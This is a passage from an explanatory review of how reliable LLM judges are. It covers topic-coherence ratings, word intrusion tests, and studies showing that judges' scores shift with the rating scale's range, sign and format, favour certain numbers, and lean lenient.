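| Freedom | 3.0 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Average of all fifteen | 2.41 | 0.71 | 4.01 | 0.75 |

The two averages are close only because increases and decreases partly cancel out. The normalised score of a typical topic moved by 0.15. On the five-point scale, twelve of the fifteen topics scored exactly 4.0, and the other three scored 3.8, 4.2 and 4.2. On the three-point scale, the topics had six different average scores. The standard deviation of the normalised scores fell from 0.18 on three points to 0.02 on five, so the finer scale separated the topics much less.

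If we treat the two scales as two raters, the absolute-agreement ICC is only about 0.18. The Pearson correlation is 0.71, because the few differences between topics that remained on the five-point scale were in the same direction as on the other scale. The two topics that scored 4.2 on the five-point scale were the two that had scored 3.0 on the other, and the topic that scored 3.8 was one of three that had scored 2.0.

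With the description added, the normalised averages were 0.82 on the three-point scale and 0.76 on the five-point scale, where ten topics scored exactly 4.0. The description raised student loans from 2.2 to 3.0 on the three-point scale but left it at 4.0 on the five-point scale. This time, some topics swapped places between the scales. The BERT topic was joint third from the bottom on the three-point scale, with 2.2, and third from the top on the five-point scale, with 4.2. But an average of 4.2 can come from four 4s and one 5, so that reversal may be due to chance.

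### A steady judge could have done this

If too few options were hiding differences between the topics, more options should have revealed them. A perfectly stable evaluation of the topics could produce almost the same numbers as the twelve 4.0s, so these ratings don't show that the model had no stable evaluation.

Suppose a judge has a fixed evaluation of each topic, from 0 to 1, and rounds it to the nearest available score. If all fifteen topics lie between 0.625 and 0.875, they all get a 4 on the 1–5 scale. On the 1–3 scale, those below 0.75 get a 2 and those above it get a 3.

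A topic at 0.68 would then go from a normalised 0.50 to 0.75, as Zika did. One at 0.82 would fall from 1.00 to 0.75, roughly as freedom did. A little randomness between runs would give topics near the boundary a mixture of 2s and 3s, and so averages such as 2.4. The coarser scale separated these topics better because one of its boundaries happened to fall in the middle of them.

The labels are another possible explanation. On the three-point scale, the model had to choose between "moderately related" and "very related". On the five-point scale it could choose "related", and it nearly always did. For the Zika topic, "moderately related" was still available at the same normalised position, 0.50, but the model no longer chose it. The numbers and the labels changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Fifteen topics is also a small sample for this purpose, and larger experiments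 have since varied the scale over many more texts.

### Do the scores follow what readers think?

The comparison with readers tests construct validity, and the model did badly on it. Of the statements that readers rated, the closest to the prompt was that the words have a connected meaning. Without the description, the correlation between readers' agreement with this statement and the model's scores was −0.43 on the three-point scale and −0.61 on the five-point scale, so the model tended to give higher scores to topics whose words seemed less connected to readers. For example, Freedom got 3 out of 3 in every run, with and without the description, but was the topic for which readers agreed least with the statement.

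Hingmire and colleagues report that none of these correlations is statistically significant. Elsewhere in the paper they use a strict 0.1% threshold, and a correlation over fifteen topics must be about 0.76 in size to pass it. At the more usual 5% threshold, 0.51 is enough, and at least four of their forty correlations pass, all in the wrong direction. But about two in forty would be expected to pass by chance, and the −0.61 depends heavily on three topics, because the other twelve have identical scores. There is no sign in the data that the scores follow readers' judgements, but there is too little data to show that the scores tend to be the opposite of those judgements.

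Readers knew which collection the words came from, so the comparison is fairer when the prompt also gives the model a description of the collection. With that prompt, the correlations with connected meaning are −0.13 and −0.14, both close to zero.

The range of coherence among the topics matters even more. None of the fifteen topics averaged below 3.6 out of 5 in the model's ratings, and readers found sensible labels for most of them. Stammbach and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 came from topics that ranged from clear to meaningless. Both studies could be right, because a model may be able to tell clear topics from meaningless ones but not to rank fifteen fairly coherent ones.

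Across the fifteen topics, readers' agreement that the words had a connected meaning correlated at 0.78 to 0.88 with their agreement with the three statements about interpretability. A score that captured connected meaning as readers saw it would therefore probably have followed the other three statements as well. This weakens another possible objection, that the prompt asked about related words while most of the statements were about something else, such as how easy the topic was to label. The prompt is also a little inconsistent, since its last line asks for the topic's "overall appropriateness".

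The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow warning about GPT-3.5-Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. The model did not help in choosing among decent topics, and its coherence score did not measure how well readers understood them. Stammbach and colleagues found a related limit when they used ChatGPT's ratings to choose the number of topics. On Wikipedia articles, the average coherence rating had a correlation of −0.38 with how well the topics matched broad human categories, and 0.03 for narrow ones. When they instead had the model label the documents in each topic and checked whether the labels agreed, the correlation was 0.72 in both cases. On a collection of legislative bills, the two methods did about equally well.

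Hingmire and colleagues collected only ratings, so their results do not show whether the model detected differences that its scores did not reflect. Mistral's repetitiveness scores are better evidence that a model can detect differences without rating them differently, because its lists varied while its ratings did not.

### Finding the intruder instead

Word intrusion avoids some of these problems. The researcher knows which word doesn't belong, so each answer can be marked right or wrong without human raters, and there is no rating scale to choose. Tan and D'Souza planted an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", in a hundred topics from each of two collections. Their judges found it in 77% to 93% of cases.

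The test still involves choices that affect the result:

- **The number of words.** Prouteau and colleagues showed five words instead of six, which raises the success rate of pure guessing from 17% to 20%.
- **The intruder.** In the same study, students found intruders slightly less often when their meaning was closer to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). Some topic models got easier intruders than others, although correcting for this did not change their ranking.
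- **The definition of success.** Tan and D'Souza count an answer as correct even if the judge lists other words too, so a judge that listed every word would score 100%.

The test also has no right answer if nobody plants an intruder. Rahimi and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of a topic's words were intruders, and treated a longer list as a sign of a worse topic. Hingmire and colleagues illustrate a problem with this method by imagining a researcher from India whose topic includes "shared", "subtask", "hindi", "teams" and "tamil". She reads the topic as being about competitions in processing Indian languages, but ChatGPT picked "hindi" as the intruder.

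Intrusion tests, in which people look for a planted word, and ratings can give different results for the same topic. Hoyle and colleagues' *New York Times* data include a topic made of words from death notices, such as "condolences", "mourns" and "esteemed". People rated it 2.60 out of 3, but only 23% of them found the intruder, not much better than guessing. People rated a topic of earnings abbreviations only 1.60, but 77% found the intruder. An unrelated word can be easy to spot even when the other words mean little to the reader.

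A judge can also find the intruder without understanding what distinguishes one topic from another. Hingmire and colleagues describe two topics from a survey about immigration that share five of their top words. The original researchers labelled one as jail followed by deportation and the other as deportation without prison. A judge could spot the intruder in both lists and miss the one difference that mattered to the study. ChatGPT and people found intruders in different topics, so a judge's success shows at most that a topic is coherent to that judge.

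Some newer methods also use the documents. Yang, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, evaluate topics together with the model's representation of documents by measuring how well they agree with words from a language model. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *ProxAnn*, have a judge read documents from one topic, name the category they belong to, and then decide which other documents fit it. This is much closer to what people use topic models for. They also gave the task to crowdworkers and found that the best LLM judges were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. How demanding that standard is depends on how much the annotators disagree.

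## How far do scores move when only the scale changes?

Changing the scale moves an LLM judge's score by about a tenth of the scale's width on average, and puts roughly one text in five into a different category. These figures come from Jo and colleagues, who had five models score 11,700 texts on sixteen scales. Even a perfectly consistent judge's scores would move somewhat, because coarse scales force rounding, and random variation between runs probably adds more. The clearest effect of the scale itself is on toxicity ratings, which rise sharply when the scale includes negative numbers.

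### An earlier comparison

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, measured how consistent judges are both between repeated runs and between scales. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and four small open models on harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts for each. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. (Li and colleagues, who compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, describe it as a Pearson correlation, but Lee and colleagues used Pearson correlations only to compare the judges with GPT-4.)

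Scores from 1 to 5 agreed better with scores from 1 to 10 than with answers on a five-step verbal scale running from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Yes/no answers agreed poorly with scores from 1 to 10. Mistral, one of the small open models, was the most consistent judge overall, although GPT-3.5-Turbo did best on a general test of chatbot ability.

Jo and colleagues' experiment directly measures how far a typical score moves, whereas an alpha measures only how well two sets of scores agree.

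### Sixteen scales

Jo and colleagues varied three features of the scale:

- **Format:** a continuous scale allows decimals, while an ordinal one allows only whole numbers.
- **Range:** the scale has 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** a signed scale is centred on 0, such as −2 to 2, while an unsigned one has no negative numbers, such as 1 to 5.

Five models rated 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 comments from news sites for toxicity. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting. Each model was given a short prompt and a longer one that added a rubric. The toxicity rubric, for example, had the model score insults, threats, profanity and two other dimensions before giving an overall score.

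The analysis compares only pairs of scales that differ in one feature. For example, whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from −2 to 2 differ only in sign. Of the 40 pairs, 8 differ in format, 24 in range and 8 in sign.

### Distance and category

For each pair of scales, numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's two normalised scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| z_{i,s} - z_{i,t} \right|$$

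Here $z_{i,s}$ is the normalised score of text $i$ on scale $s$, $z_{i,t}$ is its score on scale $t$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Jo and colleagues also divide the range from 0 to 1 into thirds, which for toxicity mean "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". They use three categories because a 3-point scale has only three possible scores. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts whose category changes from one scale to the other.

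The two measures can give different results. A toxicity score that rises from 0.30 to 0.36 moves very little, but it crosses the line at one third, so the text goes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". A score that rises from 0.70 to 0.95 moves about four times as far but stays in the top category. The first change would matter more to someone who removes comments above a cut-off, and the second to someone who compares degrees of toxicity.

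These are the averages over all tasks, models and prompts:

| Feature that changes | Average shift in normalised score | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of 0.1 of the scale's range is 0.4 points on a 1–5 scale or 2 points on a 0–20 scale. Changing the sign moved scores the least but changed the most categories, which can happen when many scores lie near a boundary between categories.

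Neither measure shows whether the order of the texts changed. Averages over many texts can keep their order even when individual scores move. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used scales that included unusual ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, and found that average scores shifted while the ranking of eight models stayed the same.

### Toxicity moves most

Between 29% and 40% of comments changed toxicity category, depending on which feature changed. The range was 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

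Whether the scale includes negative numbers has a particularly large effect on toxicity ratings. On continuous unsigned scales, 12% to 22% of comments landed in the top third, compared with 47% to 52% on continuous signed scales. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it is the middle of the scale. If a model gives a harmless comment 0 and a slightly rude one 2, their normalised scores are 0 and 0.2 on a 0–10 scale, but 0.5 and 0.7 on a −5 to 5 scale. On the signed scale, the harmless comment therefore counts as moderately toxic and the rude one as extremely toxic.

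The toxicity prompt's instructions were to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, so a model that gave such a text 0 on a signed scale was not following them. Negative numbers make more sense for the other two tasks, where the scale runs between opposites and 0 can mean neutral. Toxicity runs from absence to presence, and it is hard to say what a toxicity of −3 would mean. But toxicity was the only quality of this kind in the experiment, so something else about the task could also be responsible.

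*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found the same problem in an independent experiment. The study had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each on four scales, and compared the results with human ratings. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Switching between the other three scales changed a judge's average error by only 0.07 points.

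That is about 0.01 in normalised terms, far below Jo and colleagues' 0.1, but the two figures measure different things. In an average error, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low, whereas Jo and colleagues' measure counts every movement. A judge whose scores moved a lot in both directions could therefore look steady by average error but unsteady by their measure.

### Rubrics, reasoning and the choice of model

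Rubrics made almost no difference to sensitivity, which for each of the three features was within 0.007 of its value without a rubric. Jo and colleagues designed this comparison to test two explanations for why scores move. If the cause is vague criteria, a rubric should steady the scores, but if it is the difficulty of turning a judgement into a number, a rubric should not help much. The result favours the second explanation.

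Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts did help with toxicity ratings. With their shortest prompts, 45% of model-scale combinations had an average error above 0.2 points, or 27% if the −3 to 3 scale is excluded. With the longest prompts, these shares fell to 15% and 10%. The longest prompts explained what values on the scale meant and included scored examples, whereas Jo and colleagues' rubrics mainly described what to look for in the text. Guidance on using the scale may therefore help even when guidance on the criteria does not, though the experiments also used different texts and mostly different models.

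Scores shifted slightly less when the models reasoned more before scoring. Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the three open models at higher reasoning settings. From the lowest to the highest setting, the average shift fell by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. Category changes fell by 1.1 percentage points for format and 2.6 for sign, but did not clearly change for range. For Qwen, category changes between ranges rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

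Qwen was the most sensitive of the five models and Gemini the least, but the choice of model mattered much less than the task. Jo and colleagues had 1,200 estimates of each kind of sensitivity, one for every combination of scale pair, task, model and prompt. They calculated how much of the variation among these estimates each factor explains:

| Factor | Average shift | Category changes |
|---|---|---|
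| Which two scales they compared | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Particular scales combined with particular tasks | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompt | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All other combinations | 11.6% | 14.9% |

The 8.9% means that the share of texts changing category depends much more on what the model is rating than on which two scales are involved. It doesn't mean that scales hardly affect categories, because each of the 1,200 estimates already measures the effect of changing the scale. If every change of scale had moved exactly 20% of texts into a new category, there would be no variation to explain, but the scores would still depend on the scale.

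The task matters so much partly because it determines how many scores lie near a boundary. Most film reviews scored clearly low or clearly high, so a modest shift did not move them across one. For the average shift, the number of points on the scale and the use of decimals account for most of the 40.3%, as we would expect if rounding plays a large part.

### How much of this is rounding?

If a judge's evaluations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to the nearest score on a whole-number 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues found an average shift of 0.146 between continuous and whole-number scales of this range, so rounding could explain most of that shift.

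On a 21-point scale, neighbouring scores are 0.05 apart, so rounding to the nearest score changes a text's score by at most 0.025. The observed shift was 0.078, so at least 0.053 of it must have another cause.

Category changes show this even more clearly. On the 3-point scale, rounding moves evaluations of 0.25 to 0.33 and of 0.67 to 0.75 into the middle third. If texts were evenly spread, that would be about 17% of them, compared with less than 2% on the 21-point scale. Yet the share of texts that changed category between the two formats stayed between 18.2% and 20.1% at all four ranges.

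Between signed and unsigned scales, 16.3% of texts changed category when the scales were ordinal and 24.4% when they were continuous. Rounding to the available scores can't explain these changes. A −2 to 2 scale and a 1–5 scale offer the same five normalised scores, and the ordinal versions also have the same verbal labels, so a judge could give the same verdict on both.

Changing the range of ordinal scales moved scores by 0.128 on average. This result is harder to interpret because part of the shift may be a sensible response to the labels. For political leaning, the lowest score means "left" on the 3-point scale but "far left" on the 5-point scale, where "left" is one step up. A model that consistently rates a sentence "left" will therefore give it a normalised score of 0 on the 3-point scale and 0.25 on the 5-point scale.

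On continuous scales, changing the range still moved scores by 0.068, although decimals would have let the models give the same normalised score every time. The models may tend to round, since Jo and colleagues found that scores clustered on whole numbers and midpoints. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found similar clustering when three judges scored 15,406 chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available scores, and 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. After adjusting for how unevenly the judges used the scores, the scale was equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 levels.

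A coarser scale can match human labels better or worse, depending on the task. For sentiment, scores on the 3-point ordinal scales had the lowest rank correlation with human ratings, 0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales. For political leaning, agreement was best with 3 points and worst with 21. This is probably largely because the sentiment labels are averages of many ratings, which a 3-point scale can't reproduce, while the political labels have only three categories.

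### How much is noise?

Jo and colleagues report no repeat runs on the same scale, so their figures combine the effect of the scale with ordinary variation between runs. That variation could be large, because the three open models ran at temperature 1.0. Suppose a judge gives a text 3 out of 5 in 70% of runs and 4 in the other 30%. Two runs on the same scale would then differ by 0.25 in 42% of cases, for an average difference of 0.105. If every text were like this, this variation alone would produce a shift as large as the one they found.

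The margins of error are narrow, but they don't measure how much the same texts' scores would change in a second run. For format, the 95% interval for the average shift is 0.097 to 0.099. Jo and colleagues calculated it by resampling the texts, so it shows only that a different sample of similar texts would give much the same average.

Other experiments give some idea of how much judges vary between runs, though none used the same tasks:

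- In *ListQA* (2026), a judge marked 9,045 answers to factual questions from each of three models, five times over at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time.
- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna repeated its verdict in 71 of 82 cases on ordinal scales.
- Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers to 500 prompts. Even at temperature zero, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts.

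By these standards, noise could account for much of the 8% to 10% of film reviews that changed category.

Lee and colleagues measured how consistently models rated some of their harmlessness texts, both between repeated runs on the same scale and between scales. GPT-4's alpha was 0.954 between runs on the 1–5 scale, 0.961 between runs on the 1–10 scale and 0.942 between the two scales, so changing the scale lowered agreement only slightly. For a small Llama model at temperature 0.1, alpha was 0.951 and 0.997 between runs but only 0.688 between scales, a gap that noise between runs can't explain.

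Yorke separates the effect of changing a prompt from run-to-run variation by running each version twice and subtracting the average disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between versions. When the judging criteria changed to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. Identical runs disagreed on 21.2% of outcomes under the old criteria and 19.3% under the new ones, which left an effect of 6.7 percentage points. The same calculation would work for rating scales, but every scale would have to be run twice.

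But random variation can't explain the toxicity result, where the share of comments in the top third rose from at most 22% on continuous unsigned scales to about half on signed ones. Noise moves scores in both directions and, if it is similar on both kinds of scale, leaves the overall distribution much the same.

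## Why do the numbers on the scale affect the score?

The numbers on the scale affect the score partly because LLM judges favour certain numbers, such as 7.0 or 95, even when the ends of the scale change. If 7.0 is the top of one scale but not of another, the same rating produces different normalised scores. Experiments have demonstrated this habit, along with a tendency to avoid low scores when there is little hard evidence. Explanations for both habits are mostly conjecture.

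### The pull of 7.0

Kim and colleagues had judges score the same answers on thirteen scales, including 0–1, 0–1000 and unusual ranges such as −3.7 to 8.9. The questions came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, science, coding, chat, instruction following and writing. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the main set of answers and also judged them, and the study included sixteen other judges for comparison. The researchers asked each judge for one number between the minimum and the maximum, based on correctness, completeness and quality, but did not explain what any number meant. All judges ran at temperature zero.

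On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9% of 2,284 answers. The researchers then tried some extra scales with awkward ends, including one from 6.2 to 7.2. There it gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which normalises to

$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 0.80$$

An answer that got full marks on the first scale therefore often scored only 80% on the second. The table shows the results for six of the extra scales. Its last column gives the share of answers whose normalised score, out of 100, differed by more than 10 points from their score on a 0–100 scale.

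| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of answers | Normalised | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 1.00 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 0.80 | 81.5% |
| 3.0–4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 0.90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 1.00 | 12.1% |
| 3.33–4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 1.00 | 12.4% |

The first two rows make the best comparison. Both scales are one point wide, and 7.0 was the most frequent score on both. Raising both ends of the scale by 0.2 meant that 7.0 was no longer the maximum, and disagreement rose from 16.0% to 81.5%.

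A love of round numbers can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 3.7–4.7 scale the favourite was 4.6, which isn't round, and on the 3.33–4.07 scale GPT-5-mini gave the true maximum more often than any other score, although 4.0 was available. Kim and colleagues put the stability of the 1.3–2.04 scale down to frequent scores of 2.0, which normalises to 0.95. Their detailed results show that 2.04 was more common and 2.0 only a second peak, but either choice leaves a good answer near the top. (The 59.2% is also a little fragile. A 4.6 lies exactly 10 points below full marks, so whether it counts as more than 10 may depend on how the software rounds.)

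The width of the scale also matters. Stretching a scale from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74 reduced disagreement from 16.0% to 9.6%. This makes sense if judges miss the maximum by a small fixed amount, because a miss of 0.2 is 20% of a scale one point wide but only 1.3% of a scale fifteen points wide.

These percentages depend on the reference scale, which is 0–100 in the experiment with awkward ends and 0–5 in the comparison of the original thirteen scales. For the 0.74–1.48 scale, 28.8% of scores on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard moved by more than 10 points relative to 0–5, but 13.8% did relative to 0–100. One likely reason is that GPT-5-mini's average on Arena-Hard was the equivalent of 97.4 out of 100 on the 0–5 scale, compared with 93.3 on the 0–100 scale. A judge that gives a response a few points less than 100 on the 0–100 scale may give it 5 out of 5 on the 0–5 scale, which makes a drop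 on another scale look bigger.

On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. If a judge uses only whole numbers, rounding to the nearest score on the 0–5 scale can move a text by at most 10 points, so rounding on that scale alone probably explains few of the 14.2%.

### Telling the judge what the top score means

If GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 because it didn't connect 7.2 with an excellent answer, stating the connection should solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried this with an instruction to use the maximum for "a fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum for a completely incorrect one, and values in between for partly correct ones. In a separate condition, the prompt listed the permitted scores (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) without explaining them. This table shows the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that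 differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Permitted scores listed | Maximum and minimum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
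| Arena-Hard (chat) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The strongest causal evidence in the paper comes from MATH-500, where the explanation removed nearly all the disagreement. The answers and the numbers on the scale were the same as before, so the original problem must have been that the model failed to match good answers to the top of the scale, not that it judged them to be worse.

On Arena-Hard, most of the disagreement remained, and GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to only 24.2% of answers, compared with 95.4% on MATH-500. Perhaps the judge favours 7.0 more strongly there. The instruction also sets a high standard, since a solution to an equation can be fully correct but chat advice is rarely perfect. The 0–5 scores seem to come from the original prompt, which did not mention perfection, so the judge may have applied a stricter standard on the other scale. Using the same instruction on both scales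 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Listing the permitted scores helped with mathematics but did little for chat, so simply showing the model that 7.2 is available isn't enough.

### Which tasks, and which judges?

Scores changed more between scales when the judge had to assess quality than when it could check an answer. Averaged over the twelve scales, 19.9% of scores on the judgement-heavy benchmarks differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on the checkable ones. For differences of more than 20 points, the figures were 7.9% and 3.6%. A correct answer belongs at the top of any scale, but the judge has to work out where a fairly good essay falls on each new one.

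The division between judgement-heavy and checkable benchmarks isn't clean. Arena-Hard, which Kim and colleagues count as judgement-heavy, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than three of the four checkable benchmarks. IFEval, which they also count as judgement-heavy, had the highest rate, 26.0%, but it is arguably quite checkable because it tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. Without IFEval, the judgement-heavy average falls to 17.9%.

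Differences between judges are much larger. Kim and colleagues compared judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers, measuring how well each one separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three correct answers score 5, 5 and 3, and two incorrect ones score 3 and 1. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. A judge that guessed at random would get 0.5.

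The next table sets each judge's AUROC beside the movement of its scores between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales:

| Judge | AUROC | Moved by more than 10 points | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
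| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

Llama-3.1-70B distinguishes correct from incorrect answers fairly well, yet almost all its scores changed with the scale. The average shift was 41 points, larger than the 24-point gap between its average scores for correct and incorrect answers on the 0–5 scale. A pass mark chosen on one scale would give meaningless results on the other. A judge that treated 1.0 as full marks would produce shifts of roughly this size, since 1.0 normalises to only 0.35 on the 0.74–1.48 scale, but the paper doesn't report Llama's raw scores.

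AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. But the paper reports one AUROC per judge, not one per scale, so these figures don't show whether Llama's ordering stayed the same when the scale changed. Better judges were generally steadier, and larger models were often steadier than smaller ones in the same family. In the Qwen3 family, however, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores moved less often than the 32-billion-parameter model's (15.7% against 21.0%).

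The language of the prompt also affects how much the scale changes the score. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers with Korean instructions instead of English ones, the share of Arena-Hard scores that differed between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales rose from 28.8% to 53.8%. Across four benchmarks, it gave the maximum of 1.48 in 33.9% of cases with English instructions, 21.9% with Korean, 14.3% with Chinese and 38.7% with Japanese. The numerals were the same in every language, so their effect on the score doesn't depend on the numerals alone. Kim and colleagues write that the mechanisms "remain unclear".

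### Reluctance to give low scores

The top of the scale matters so much partly because judges put so many texts there. Girrbach and colleagues' chatbot judges also bunched their scores near the top. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested whether clear instructions would spread such scores out. In the study, GPT-5-mini used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

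When the scale had ordinary labels, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", about 60% of executives got a 3. A second prompt defined each score by rank, with 1 for the worst 20% of executives, 2 for the next 20%, and so on. Following it correctly would put 20% of executives in each category, but GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to only 0.2% (one of about 500) and a 2 to 3.4%. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out a little, but still only 0.8% got a 1.

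Two habits are at work here, leniency and bunching in the middle, and the second isn't always a mistake. Rilke and Sliwka also gave GPT-5-mini data on workers who had typed out the text in hard-to-read images. Each worker had completed ten pages of ten images, and the model saw the result of one random page, along with the average and spread for all workers. It had to rate each worker from 0 to 100, where the rating should match the percentage correct over all ten pages. Its ratings closely followed the line

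$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{percentage correct on the page}$$

A worker with 3 out of 10 on the page was therefore rated about 36, not 30. This is sensible because the average worker got 42.5% right and one page is a noisy sample, so the best guess lies between 30% and 42.5%. The ratings nearly matched the best linear prediction from the data. By the same logic, a judge that has little information about an executive has some reason to choose the middle category.

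Uncertainty doesn't explain the leniency. If GPT-5-mini had been unsure about everyone and equally likely to err in either direction, the executives' average rank would still have been 3, but it was 3.57.

Leniency shrank when the evidence became clearer. In a second study, the model rated job applications that another run of GPT-5-mini had written at five levels of quality. With ordinary labels, most of the worst applications got a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. This may not be an error, since an application in the bottom fifth isn't necessarily "unsatisfactory". When scores were defined by rank and each prompt contained five applications, about a fifth of the applications got each score. For the typing workers, defining scores by rank removed the leniency even when the model rated one worker at a time, although with ordinary labels 56.5% still got the middle score.

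The same model used the same five numbers in all three studies, so a general tendency to avoid writing "1" can't explain why it rarely gave low ratings. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn a positive bias from their training texts, which tend to be positive about performance, and about business leaders in particular. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results, because a model would rely on that bias most when it had no data to judge from.

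Judges don't all bunch their scores in the same place. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), on scoring in medicine, cites several studies in which judges avoided both extremes. Bunching also doesn't necessarily reflect a shallow reading of the text. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points. On the essays that several judges graded, all fifteen of its scores were 3.5 or 7.5, while another judge's ranged from 4 to 10. Its written justifications were still coherent legal analyses, so the study interprets the pattern as the scale collapsing into pass and fail rather than a collapse in its reasoning.

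### How a score becomes text

An LLM writes its score in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and produces. If a model writes 7.2 as "7", "." and "2", the probability of that score is

$$P(\text{7}) \times P(\text{.} \mid \text{7}) \times P(\text{2} \mid \text{7.}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{7.2})$$

where each factor depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. To give the maximum on a 6.2–7.2 scale, it must choose "2" where "0" is also available. On a 6.0–7.0 scale, "7" alone will do. This may be why 7.0 is so common on both, but it is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini managed to write 4.07 so often. Models also split numbers into tokens in different ways.

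*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) gives more direct evidence about these probabilities. Small Llama and Qwen models rated 1,600 news summaries on four five-point scales: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. When rating coherence on the 2–6 scale, the Llama models mostly gave a 4 and the Qwen models mostly gave a 2. On the 0–4 scale, two of the Qwen models again favoured 2 as the first token, while the most frequent human score was 3. The preference was weaker in a larger Qwen model.

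Qwen's 2s on the 0–4 scale and Llama's 4s on the 2–6 scale could reflect a preference for the midpoint rather than for a particular digit. Some of Qwen's 2s on the 2–6 scale may have been failures to answer, because Fujinuma recorded unreadable answers as the lowest score.

The proposed remedy also serves as a test. Contrastive decoding runs a large and a small model from the same family on the same prompt and computes

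$$\log p_{\text{large}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

for each possible score, where $\lambda$ controls how much the small model counts. Suppose the large model gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are about −0.58 for 4 and 0.24 for 5, so the judge now answers 5. The calculation penalises any score that the small model favours heavily, on the assumption that a small model's favourites reflect habit more than judgement.

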